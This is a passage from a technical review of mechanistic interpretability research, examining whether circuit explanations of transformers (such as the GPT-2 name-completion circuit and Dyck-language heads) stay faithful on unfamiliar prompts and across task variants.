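They projected the queries and keys of one head at a time and counted how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters the original had predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification, but it rests on only three training runs. Because the original was right on all of these characters, every disagreement is an error by the simplified model, so the comparison could reveal underestimates of the original's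 accuracy but not overestimates.

The size of the gap depended on what the model had to predict. It was small for whitespace and Java's reserved words, which a model can often guess from nearby characters. It was larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function, where the model has to retrieve a particular item. Simplifying one head to 16 of its 64 directions reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in an unseen language. This head appears to be part of an *induction* mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The dropped directions evidently matter more to this mechanism in the other languages than in Java.

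Deeper Java functions produced no visible gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other features of the context help predict the right bracket, so a slightly damaged attention head does less harm. A Dyck language lacks these features. An artificial task may therefore exaggerate how much a simplification matters on ordinary text.

### Why the copies diverge

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the problem lies in the data used for the simplification, in which case adding deeper sentences to the sample would restore the directions that SVD dropped. The second is that the model may represent a feature weakly even though the sample contains it. A method that keeps only the largest directions will then discard that feature, which the model needs for harder inputs but not for easy ones.

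The appendix result supports the second account for unseen structures. The directions came from ordinary training sentences, and the copies diverged on new sentences from the same source, so a missing type of input can't explain the divergence. An unrepresentative sample is also unlikely, since 1,000 sentences contain far more than enough queries and keys to estimate four directions. For greater depth, either account could be right. The one-hot copy uses no sample, so only something like the second account can apply to it. It discards the minor attention weights, which hardly matter unless the nesting is deep.

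A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that a gap need not appear. The researchers trained models on SCAN, a dataset of instructions such as "turn thrice", which the model has to expand into "TURN TURN TURN". In one test, the model had to expand longer instructions containing "jump", a verb that had occurred only by itself in training. The model was about 99% accurate, and the simplified heads matched it as well as they did on familiar instructions. Earlier work had found that models which generalise well on this test place "jump" close to the other verbs, so directions fitted to those verbs would probably suit "jump" too. In a second test, with instructions longer than any in training, the model was about 60% accurate and a small, consistent gap appeared.

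*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests the role of the data more directly. It studies *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features, and *transcoders*, which use such features to imitate a layer's computation. The toy network has 256 hidden neurons and 4, 8 or 16 outputs. The outputs are a linear function of the hidden layer, so at most that many of the 256 directions can affect them, and these directions are known exactly. The explainer is trained on ordinary inputs, then both it and the network are kept fixed while the inputs shift by controlled amounts. The faithfulness gap grew as the *second moments* of the activations (the average products of pairs of activation values) changed. Second moments also determine which directions SVD selects. This is good evidence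 for the first account, at least in a network of that size.

More elaborate copies of this sort have since become common for large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists it as an open problem whether these copies learn the model's own mechanisms or only reproduce its behaviour. For instance, if researchers find no "deception circuits" in the copy, it is unclear whether they can conclude that the model has none.

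### When the model itself generalises

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for the idea that an explanation extends further when the model has learned a simple general rule. The researchers translated small trained transformers into programs in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The direct translation can run to millions of lines, so they pruned every part that had little effect on the output and replaced other parts with simple standard operations. They counted a program as successful if it matched the model's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

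The researchers trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. Some models generalised to the longer inputs on eight of 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting or copying, and the method produced short programs from those models. The models generalised on 14 of 17 formal languages, and the method succeeded on nine of those 14. It failed on all the models that did not generalise. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the method reduced a translation of 16,201,616 lines to three.

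One of the programs handles a Dyck language with a single bracket type and a maximum depth of four. It measures what share of the tokens so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker, and then applies thresholds:

- an opening bracket may follow if openings minus closings is less than 4;
- a closing bracket may follow if there are more openings than closings;
- the string may end if the two numbers are equal.

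These rules make no reference to a particular length, unlike a circuit diagram that ties each connection to a fixed position.

This result may not contradict Friedman and colleagues, because the tests differ. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted the programs from inputs of up to 150 tokens, and the programs passed a held-out test of how well they matched the model on new inputs from the same range. An outside-domain test would involve extracting a program from inputs of up to 50 tokens and checking whether it still matches the model at 150. Their bracket language is also easier than Friedman and colleagues', since a model only has to count when there is one type of bracket but has to find each bracket's partner when there are 20.

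*Which Circuit is it?*, a series of blog posts by a writer who uses the name unruly abstractions, studies the question in networks small enough to list every possible subcircuit. The networks compute logic gates, mostly XOR. As in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs. The series then tried inputs far from those four. For example, it replaced (0, 1) with (0, 10), for which the right answer is still 1. The outputs still did not distinguish the two leading candidates.

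The subcircuits' behaviour away from the four inputs depended heavily on how the network was trained. When it had trained on noisy inputs, it learned something close to the ideal boundary between 0 and 1, and the leading subcircuits followed that boundary fairly well. When it had trained with almost no noise, the subcircuits behaved very differently from one another. One coped better with noise and another with scaled inputs, so neither was the better explanation overall. The author suggests that tests on outputs are only as reliable as the full network's learned version of the underlying rule, and presents this as a pattern in a toy setting. This can't fully explain the divergence, because Friedman and colleagues' models handled unseen structures almost perfectly and the projected copies still diverged.

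The series also tested changing neurons outside each subcircuit. The output changed little while those neurons' values stayed in the normal range, but extreme values disrupted it for every subcircuit. Swapping activations between pairs of inputs did identify one set of neurons as the best explanation, but several ways of connecting those neurons remained tied.

### Predicting the rule without explaining it

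Li and colleagues found that many parts of a model can change roles when the inputs change, yet can still be used to predict how the model will behave. They trained 270 small classifiers to accept or reject strings with one type of bracket. In training, every string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested properly, or did neither. A model could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. The out-of-distribution test used strings such as `())(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but don't nest properly.

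All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they behaved differently on new ones. Some counted brackets, some checked the nesting, and a third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. The third group can't have relied on that shortcut for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer on half of the familiar strings they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect the shortcut is left over from early training and that the model suppresses it only on familiar inputs. If so, an explanation based on familiar strings could easily leave it out.

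Attention patterns on familiar strings helped to predict which rule a model would follow. Models were more likely to check the nesting on new strings if they had a head whose attention distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. A similar signal also helped to predict the rule followed by 79 language models that turned English statements into questions.

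The causal evidence was less helpful. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removes any such pattern. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on the new strings changed substantially (the weak correlation mentioned earlier was 0.24). For one common type of head, removing the pattern made the models follow the nesting rule more closely. A quarter of these heads also switched to the opposite set of positions on the new strings.

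So researchers can predict behaviour outside the training domain from internals observed inside it, which is more encouraging than the results on simplified copies. But the prediction came from comparing hundreds of models whose behaviour on the new strings was already known. Researchers who study one large model have no such set of models to learn from.

### From small models to large ones

These experiments do not show how often such gaps occur in large models. The size of a gap in a Dyck language depends on the number of bracket types, the depth limit and the number of directions kept, none of which has an obvious counterpart in a model trained on ordinary text.

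The gap could grow or shrink with scale. A large model often has several cues for the same prediction, as with the nested Java functions, so errors in one component may matter less. Li and colleagues likewise expect individual heads and random variation between training runs to matter less in larger models. But Friedman and colleagues, who simplified one component at a time, warn that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger discrepancies. Large models also learn many tasks at once. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though it may contain small programs for particular tasks.

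Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what would justify applying a finding about one model to another. As a test, Trott tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token throughout the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. These heads developed very similarly in different training runs, and they appeared earlier and became stronger in the larger models. Their location in the network was less consistent, so a claim about what kind of head a model will develop may transfer more easily than a claim about where to find it. Tests on the larger model are still needed to determine whether an explanation built on such a head covers the same range of inputs there.

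## Testing a published circuit on prompts its algorithm should not solve

Researchers who lack access to a model's training data need another way to choose unfamiliar prompts. If an explanation includes an algorithm in plain words, they can work out which prompts the algorithm would get wrong and run the model on those. The published explanation of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small includes such an algorithm. The circuit has also been re-tested unusually often. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, calls name completion the most-replicated task in the field.

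### The three-step algorithm

Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They sort the 26 heads into seven classes. *Duplicate token heads* attend from the second "John" to the first and write into the residual stream that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. *Previous token heads* and *induction heads* provide similar information in more steps. At the last word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* attend to the second "John" and change the queries of the *name mover heads*, which then attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", which they copy to the output. *Negative name movers* lower the score of the name they attend to, and *backup name movers*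 take over when researchers ablate the name movers.

The circuit is more specific than the algorithm because each of its nodes is a head at a particular word. A duplicate token head belongs to the circuit only at the second "John". To run the circuit, Wang and colleagues replace the output of every other head-position pair with its average over sentences that have the same template but three different names.

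### Repeating both names

Wang and colleagues found the circuit using prompts made from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Each prompt repeats exactly one of its two names. If a prompt repeats both names, step 2 removes both and step 3 has no name left to output.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on such prompts by adding a sentence that repeats the answer, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. The model's average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and it preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. As a control, they put "John" rather than "Mary" in the extra sentence, and the error rate was only 0.4%. The harm therefore came from repeating the answer, as expected from the algorithm. But the model still preferred the right name on about three quarters of the prompts that repeated the answer,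 for which the algorithm gives no answer. Wang and colleagues did not run the circuit on these prompts and wrote that their analysis did not cover them.

Nainani and colleagues ran both the model and the circuit on 200 prompts of each of three types. Their DoubleIO prompts (IO stands for indirect object) mention the answer twice, for instance by adding "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary, such as "Mary sat on a bench."

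| | Original form | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness (circuit / model) | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The model's preference for "Mary" weakens each time the prompt repeats her name, while the circuit's stays strong. On TripleIO, the model's average preference corresponds to odds of about 3.4 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the circuit's to about 24 to 1. Nainani and colleagues argue that the algorithm should choose "John" on TripleIO because it suppresses the name that occurs most often. That goes beyond Wang and colleagues' description, in which the algorithm removes every repeated name. The circuit should fail on either reading, but it is almost perfectly accurate.

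### Why the circuit does better than the model

Nainani and colleagues traced the extra success to the ablation and named it *S2 Hacking*. S2 is the second mention of the subject, here the second "John". On a DoubleIO prompt it works as follows:

1. In the intact model, duplicate token head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) responds about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John".
2. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 also respond to both. At the last word, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the two repeated names, which weakens the model's preference for "Mary".
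3. The circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at the second "John". At the second "Mary", the researchers replace their output with averages, which removes the information that "Mary" is a repeat.
4. Head 8.6 now attends to the second "John" more than twice as strongly as to the second "Mary".
5. The name movers therefore turn away from "John" and copy "Mary".

The position labels encode the correct answer. S2 is by definition the second mention of the wrong name, so a circuit that detects repeats only at S2 will suppress that name, whatever the intact model does. This causes no problem on the original prompts, because they repeat only one name.

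The intact model usually chooses correctly between the two repeated names, partly because two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mostly to the second "John" even without any ablation. The order of the names also matters, although the three-step algorithm makes no reference to it. The model does better when the answer is the first name in the prompt, and previous token head 2.2 tends to favour whichever name came first.

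### Reused heads and a failed match

Nainani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well". They searched for a new circuit on each variant and found that both new circuits contain all 26 of the original heads. The original has 110 edges. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 and the TripleIO circuit adds 20, so the original edges make up 92% and 85% of the new circuits.

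This is evidence that the model reuses the same heads on the new prompts. However, a faithfulness of 2.586 shows that the original circuit no longer matches the model on TripleIO. Edge overlap is a poor measure of how well a circuit matches the model, because a few edges can have a large effect. Adding the 10 edges reduces the circuit's logit difference on DoubleIO from 2.722 to 1.621, and adding the 20 edges reduces it on TripleIO from 3.174 to 0.974. So 15% of the TripleIO circuit's edges remove 69% of the original circuit's preference for the right name. By contrast, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits with different edges that worked equally well.

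The overlap percentages also result partly from the method. One experiment started from the original circuit and restored paths to it, and adding 10 edges to 110 gives an overlap of 92% whatever those edges do. A separate search over every head in the model is better evidence for reuse. It measured each head's effect along particular paths and found the same heads at each stage and no new name movers.

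Even the enlarged circuits fall short of the model, with faithfulness of about 0.77 on DoubleIO and 0.79 on TripleIO. (The paper's table prints 0.778 for TripleIO, but its own logit differences give 0.79.)

One could defend the original circuit on the grounds that it does not cover the second "Mary", a position absent from the original prompts. Anyone extending it to DoubleIO has to decide whether to ablate the heads at that position. Ablating them gives a faithfulness of 1.285, while keeping them wherever a name is repeated gives something close to the DoubleIO circuit, at 0.77. Wang and colleagues' description does not settle which of the two is "the circuit" on these prompts. They had also placed such prompts outside their analysis, so the mismatch limits how far one can extend their claim but does not refute it.

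The algorithm is harder to defend because, as worded, it applies to any sentence with names. On DoubleIO, the model seems to weigh two repeated names against each other rather than remove both. With only one repeated name, the two procedures would give the same answer.

### Searching for the worst prompts

A circuit can also fail on prompts of the kind used to find it. To look for such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, ran three published circuits on a million pairs of prompts each and examined the pairs with the highest KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. Each pair consists of an input prompt and a second prompt used for resample ablation.

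Besides name completion, they tested a *docstring* circuit, which predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, and a *greater-than* circuit, which completes "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. In the main experiment, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 partners. In a milder version, the partner matched the prompt more closely, for example by having the same place and object in name completion.

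| Circuit | Mean, any partner | Worst, any partner | Mean, matched partner | Worst, matched partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The matched results are the fairer test, and they still include bad failures. The name-completion circuit has a low average divergence, but its worst pair is more than 15 standard deviations above that average. In one of the worst prompts, Stephen and Jacob "had a lot of fun at the house" and Jacob gives away a necklace. The model continues with "Stephen" and the circuit with "Jacob". The ten worst prompts listed all use this "had a lot of fun" wording and mention the answer first, and the circuit repeats the subject on all ten. These prompts come from the task's own templates, so the failures count against the circuit in a way that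 failures on DoubleIO prompts do not.

The sizes of the divergences for arbitrary partners are harder to trust. One pair has a divergence of 13.50, even though the scores printed beside it show "Allison" as the top answer for both the model and the circuit. A divergence that large would normally mean the circuit gave the model's answer almost no probability.

"Kiss" and "necklace" appeared often among the failures, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. When they grouped all the prompts by object, these two did especially badly. However, the dataset contains only eight objects, and "basketball" is as common as "kiss" among the ten worst pairs with arbitrary partners. The idea remains a guess because nobody has yet identified the components that would be responsible.

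Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculate how many pairs are needed to bound a high percentile of the divergence, using a slightly higher percentile of the sample as the bound. For example, with 1,049 independent pairs, the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. The million pairs in the main experiment reuse the same 1,000 prompts and 1,000 partners, so they treat them as only 1,000 independent pairs for this purpose. No such calculation bounds the worst case. They sampled at random and sorted the results, and a deliberate search for failures might find worse ones.

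The choice of ablation accounts for some of these failures. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) got an *f* of 0.956 for Wang and colleagues' circuit with mean ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation.

### The model's own mistakes

The circuit fails systematically despite its score of 0.956. Zhang and colleagues found that, under mean ablation, it chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit gave the right answer, so it could not explain why the model had made a mistake.

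Average agreement can easily hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors, because the model errs on fewer than 1% of the original kind of prompt. A circuit that reproduced none of these errors could still agree with the model on more than 99% of those prompts.

The model might have made its errors by such narrow margins that any small inaccuracy in the circuit would reverse them. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the errors with correct answers the model had given by equally narrow margins. This reduced the gap in agreement on some other tasks, but every name-completion circuit they tested still agreed with the model less often on errors. Giving errors half the total weight in one automated search method raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

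Restoring heads that the original circuit had left out worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position, and selected 63. They then froze the enlarged circuit and tested it on 26,000 held-out prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of these errors and the enlarged one 169, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of matched size did worse, as did shifting the output towards the wrong name. However, the resulting circuit is much larger and harder to summarise in three steps.

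### One task, two families of circuits

All of these circuits are averages over many prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead trace a separate circuit for each prompt, using a single run of the model and no ablation partner. They start with the components that directly affect the answer and work backwards. When a head attends to a word, they split its attention score into contributions, each from one earlier component along one of the directions that the head reads. They remove the largest contributions until the attention drops below a threshold, and call the removed ones the *signals* that caused the attention.

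They applied this to prompts the model got right, balanced across 15 wordings and two name orders. The answer is the first name in one order ("Mary and John … John") and the second in the other ("Jack and Kelly … Jack"). The circuits from GPT-2 small split cleanly into two clusters by order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed smaller clusters by wording.

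Both clusters in GPT-2 small use name mover head 9.9, but the head receives very different signals in each. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the last word, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the answer comes first, it isn't the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 relies on broader cues about parallel structure.

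This changes how to read the original diagram. Wang and colleagues had already found that the name movers rely more on the position of the repeated name than on its identity, but they combined both orders in one circuit and one algorithm. "Remove the repeated name" describes the outcome in both orders, but the model arrives at it in partly different ways. A diagram of only heads and edges can look the same in both cases.

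This evidence has limits. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of those in GPT-2 small passed a check that they fitted better than chance. Franco and colleagues also do not trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal. Because they cluster circuits by the components and signals they contain, the clusters do not show that an explanation of one order would fail on the other. Showing this would require running one group's circuit on the other group's prompts. Rai and colleagues did this for other variants of the task, and in GPT-2 small none of the seven pairs of circuits transferred in both directions.

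Researchers still treat the original circuit as the correct answer. *CircuitKIT* checks six circuit-discovery algorithms partly by how many of Wang and colleagues' heads they find, to confirm that they pick out the right components and not just any high-scoring set. This is a reasonable way to catch programming errors, but as a measure of explanation it would penalise an algorithm for ranking other heads highly, even if those heads accounted for the model's mistakes.

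## Moving circuits between variants of the same task

Two groups of prompts can yield different circuits even if the model handles both groups in the same way, so comparing circuit diagrams is not enough to tell whether the model treats them differently. A more direct method is to find a circuit on each group and test how well it works on the other group's prompts.

### The transfer test

Rai and colleagues ran this test on *task variants*, which are versions of a task with the same rule but different wording, complexity or subject matter. They find a circuit C(i) on variant i, score it on the test prompts D(j) of variant j, and subtract the result from the score of variant j's own circuit:

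Δ(i → j) = f(C(j), D(j)) − f(C(i), D(j)).

Here f is the faithfulness score with the fully ablated baseline subtracted. Both terms of Δ use the same prompts, so Δ measures how much faithfulness is lost by using a circuit found on another variant. The generalisation gap, f(C(i), D(i)) − f(C(i), D(j)), compares one circuit's score on its own prompts with its score on variant j's prompts. If every circuit of a given size scores poorly on variant j, the gap can be large while Δ stays close to zero.

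One of the paper's tasks is *entity binding*, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. For example, if the prompt puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "key". Some variants list eight items and differ in which item the question is about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit found on first-item questions scored only 0.27 on eighth-item questions, 0.66 below the eighth-item circuit's score of 0.93. The paper's text describes this as the first-item circuit falling from 0.93 on its own prompts to 0.27, but the full table gives that circuit 0.80 on its own prompts, so its generalisation gap is 0.53.

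A score from 200 test prompts depends partly on which prompts were chosen. To allow for this, Rai and colleagues drew two bootstrap samples of a variant's test set, scored the same circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. They set the *noise floor* at the score difference that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded. The median noise floor across variants was 0.056. A transfer counts as failed if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

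### Results for 136 pairs

Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks, each with 600 discovery prompts and 200 test prompts. The tasks were entity binding, name completion, addition, and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list. They paired variants that differ in one respect and tested them on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model performed badly on.

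| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Many of the one-way transfers make intuitive sense. In Llama, a circuit for name completion with three people scored 0.98 on two-person prompts, higher than the two-person circuit's 0.90. The two-person circuit scored 0.57 on three-person prompts, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit. The model may use everything from the easy version in the hard version, plus something more. Rai and colleagues point out that two distinct mechanisms that share some parts could produce the same pattern.

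The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are their best evidence that variants of one task can rely on different mechanisms. Three of these pairs come from replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X", which broke transfer in both directions in all three models. The other four are less uniform. In two of the seven pairs, the smaller of the two shortfalls exceeded the noise floor by less than 0.02.

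The totals do not estimate how often circuits transfer in general, because entity binding, which has the most variants, supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. The noise floor covers only variation from the choice of test prompts. Rai and colleagues searched once per variant for this comparison, and a new discovery set could have given a different circuit, as happened in the bootstrap experiments of Méloux and colleagues. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the choice of discovery set.

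Other features of the test make transfer look better than it is. Only a shortfall counts as a failure, so a circuit can exceed the model's score by any amount and still pass. In Qwen, the circuit for eight-item lists scored 1.98 on two-item lists, and this large overshoot counts as a successful transfer. The passing score is also low when a variant's own circuit scores poorly. Qwen's circuit for three-item lists scored 0.41 on its own prompts, so a circuit from another variant could pass without explaining half of the model's preference.

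### One circuit for two tasks

If variants of a task can rely on different mechanisms, a circuit discovered from a mix of variants may combine their mechanisms. Rai and colleagues tested an extreme case of this by mixing two unrelated tasks. They searched for one circuit in Llama using 600 prompts, half addition and half entity binding. Every circuit in the comparison contained 5% of the model's edges.

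| Discovery prompts | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits are almost useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task. The mixed circuit shares 28% of its edges with both separate circuits, 15% with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 2% with neither. All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges. It still matches the addition circuit's score, so more than half of that circuit's edges were evidently replaceable.

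A held-out test on new prompts from the same mixture would not reveal the problem. The new prompts contain the same two tasks in the same proportions, and the circuit has edges for both, so it would still score well. Reporting a separate score for each task would not help either, because both scores are high. The scores are accurate, since the circuit does reproduce much of the model's behaviour on both tasks, but it would be a mistake to interpret the diagram as one algorithm.

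To detect the mixture, researchers have to search for a circuit using each part of the prompts separately, then test each circuit on the other part. This is easy when the parts are addition and entity binding, but within a single task researchers may not know how to divide the prompts.

The result does not hold for every mixture or search method. With edge attribution patching, the cruder gradient-based method, the same mixture gave a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so the search in effect found a circuit for addition only. When Rai and colleagues mixed name completion with sequence completion in GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit matched the dedicated name-completion circuit only once name completion made up 40% of the prompts. A circuit may therefore lack a mechanism that handles a small minority of prompts, with little effect on its average score.

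### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose extending the usual workflow by first dividing the prompts according to how the model seems to process them. For each prompt, they score every edge and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They compress each prompt's pattern of edges to 20 numbers, cluster prompts with similar patterns, and search for a circuit for each cluster. As a control, they divide the prompts at random into the same number of groups.

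The clustering method worked well on mixtures of different tasks. For GPT-2 small, it formed seven clusters, each containing only name completion or only sequence completion. Circuits from the name-completion clusters scored close to zero on almost all sequence prompts, and vice versa. Random groups contained both tasks, and their circuits worked on both.

The clustering method was less reliable within a task, even though Rai and colleagues told it how many variants to look for. On the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, 87–100% of the prompts fell into a cluster dominated by one variant. However, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants in only four of these pairs, and less clearly in a fifth pair. Random groups showed such a division in two pairs. On the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues therefore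 treat the clusters as hypotheses that still need testing.

### Different edges with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also relies on the transfer test for its finding that circuits with different edges can work equally well. Its copying task varies only the frequency of the words. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten distractors, followed by the same five words again, and the model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, measured in the Pythia models' training text. A control condition draws from all four bands in proportion to how common the words are. Three searches in each of the five conditions, for each of five models, gave 75 circuits.

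In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366, but two searches within the same band gave only 0.385. Most of the structural difference therefore arose without any change of band, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. On average, this model's circuits were 88% accurate on their own band and 86% accurate on other conditions.

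The accuracy a shared core recovers depends on how many conditions an edge must appear in to count as shared. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. Edges found in all five recovered 71% in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. This makes sense if the model has several interchangeable routes and each search keeps a different selection of them.

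One experiment started from the edges found in all five conditions, the strict core, and added back edges that the paper calls band-specific. This raised the largest model's accuracy by 0.756 on the band that supplied the edges and by 0.733 on the others. These similar gains are good evidence that the added edges are not specialised for one band. But in all five models, the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire difference in accuracy between the strict core and the full circuit. The experiment may therefore have added back every circuit edge outside the strict core, not just those unique to one band.

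Transfer also worked better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, while circuits found on more common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The paper attributes this difference to circuit size, because the search kept more edges for rare words. In a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. One-way transfer can therefore arise from the search procedure. Rai and colleagues fixed circuit size at 5% of the edges, so size cannot explain the one-way transfers they found.

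### Could the test have missed a difference?

The claim that the bands share a mechanism depends on the test's ability to detect separate ones, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes a positive control. The researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, and the first token of the prompt determined which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier copy of a token and output the token that followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the context and answer from a table memorised in training.

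Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not memory, and ablating MLP layers did the opposite. This established that the rules used different components before any search for circuits began. The researchers then ran the same search and transfer tests as in the main study:

| Circuits compared | Jaccard index | Accuracy after the swap |
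|---|---|---|
| Same rule, separate searches | 0.789 | Almost unchanged |
| Different rules | 0.211 | 0.577 |

The tests correctly separated the two rules in all six models. However, the control has one mechanism in the attention heads and another in the MLP layers, which is about as clear a division as a transformer allows, so this result does not show that the tests would detect two mechanisms that share most of their components.

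According to its power calculation, the main study's test had an 80% chance of detecting a true own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and could easily miss a smaller one. When edges were added back, the observed advantage was 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in all five models. The paper attributes this advantage to resample ablation, because it disappeared under zero ablation and was no longer significant under mean ablation.

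Neither of these checks is conclusive. Under zero ablation, the circuits in the three largest models performed near chance, so there was little accuracy to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points, larger than under resample ablation but too variable to be significant. There may still be a small difference between the bands, even though the circuits mostly do the same job.

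The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output then followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. This experiment has the advantage that it doesn't depend on any circuit. But the result comes from the layer where copying worked best, which was the final layer in three of the five models. By that layer the model has largely computed its answer, so copying would probably succeed even if the model used different mechanisms for different bands.

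### Whole components or selected edges

The results of a transfer test also depend on which edges researchers leave uncorrupted when they run a circuit. Suppose a head has edges to 200 later components, and the search selects three of them. In *edge-level* evaluation, only the three selected edges carry the head's clean output, and the other 197 carry the corrupted value. In *source-level* evaluation, all 200 edges carry the clean output because the circuit includes at least one edge from the head.

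*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* scored the edges found in all five conditions with both edge-level and source-level evaluation. Their accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, where edge-level accuracy was about 12%. Much of the source-level score therefore came from connections that the search had not selected in every condition.

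The 85-point figure applies to this deliberately incomplete circuit. The largest model's full circuits already reached 88% at the edge level, so source-level evaluation could raise their accuracy by at most 12 points. But source-level evaluation inflates accuracy most when a circuit leaves out the most, which makes it unsuitable for deciding whether a circuit is complete. In a transfer test, the unselected edges could also supply what a circuit from another variant lacks and hide a failure to transfer.

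Edge-level evaluation is the right choice for a claim about particular connections. If researchers claim only that certain heads matter, and not where those heads send their output, source-level evaluation is reasonable as long as they state that they used it.

### Is the circuit specific to its task?

A circuit may transfer well across all variants of a task yet reveal little about that task if the model uses the same parts for everything. Li and Subramani therefore measure two properties that a faithfulness score does not capture. A circuit is *consistent* if the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, and *specific* if removing it harms its own task more than other tasks.

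They find a separate circuit C(i) for each of 1,000 prompts, keeping the top 10% of components in the main results. The task's circuit S contains every component that appears in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ C(i)| / |C(i)|.

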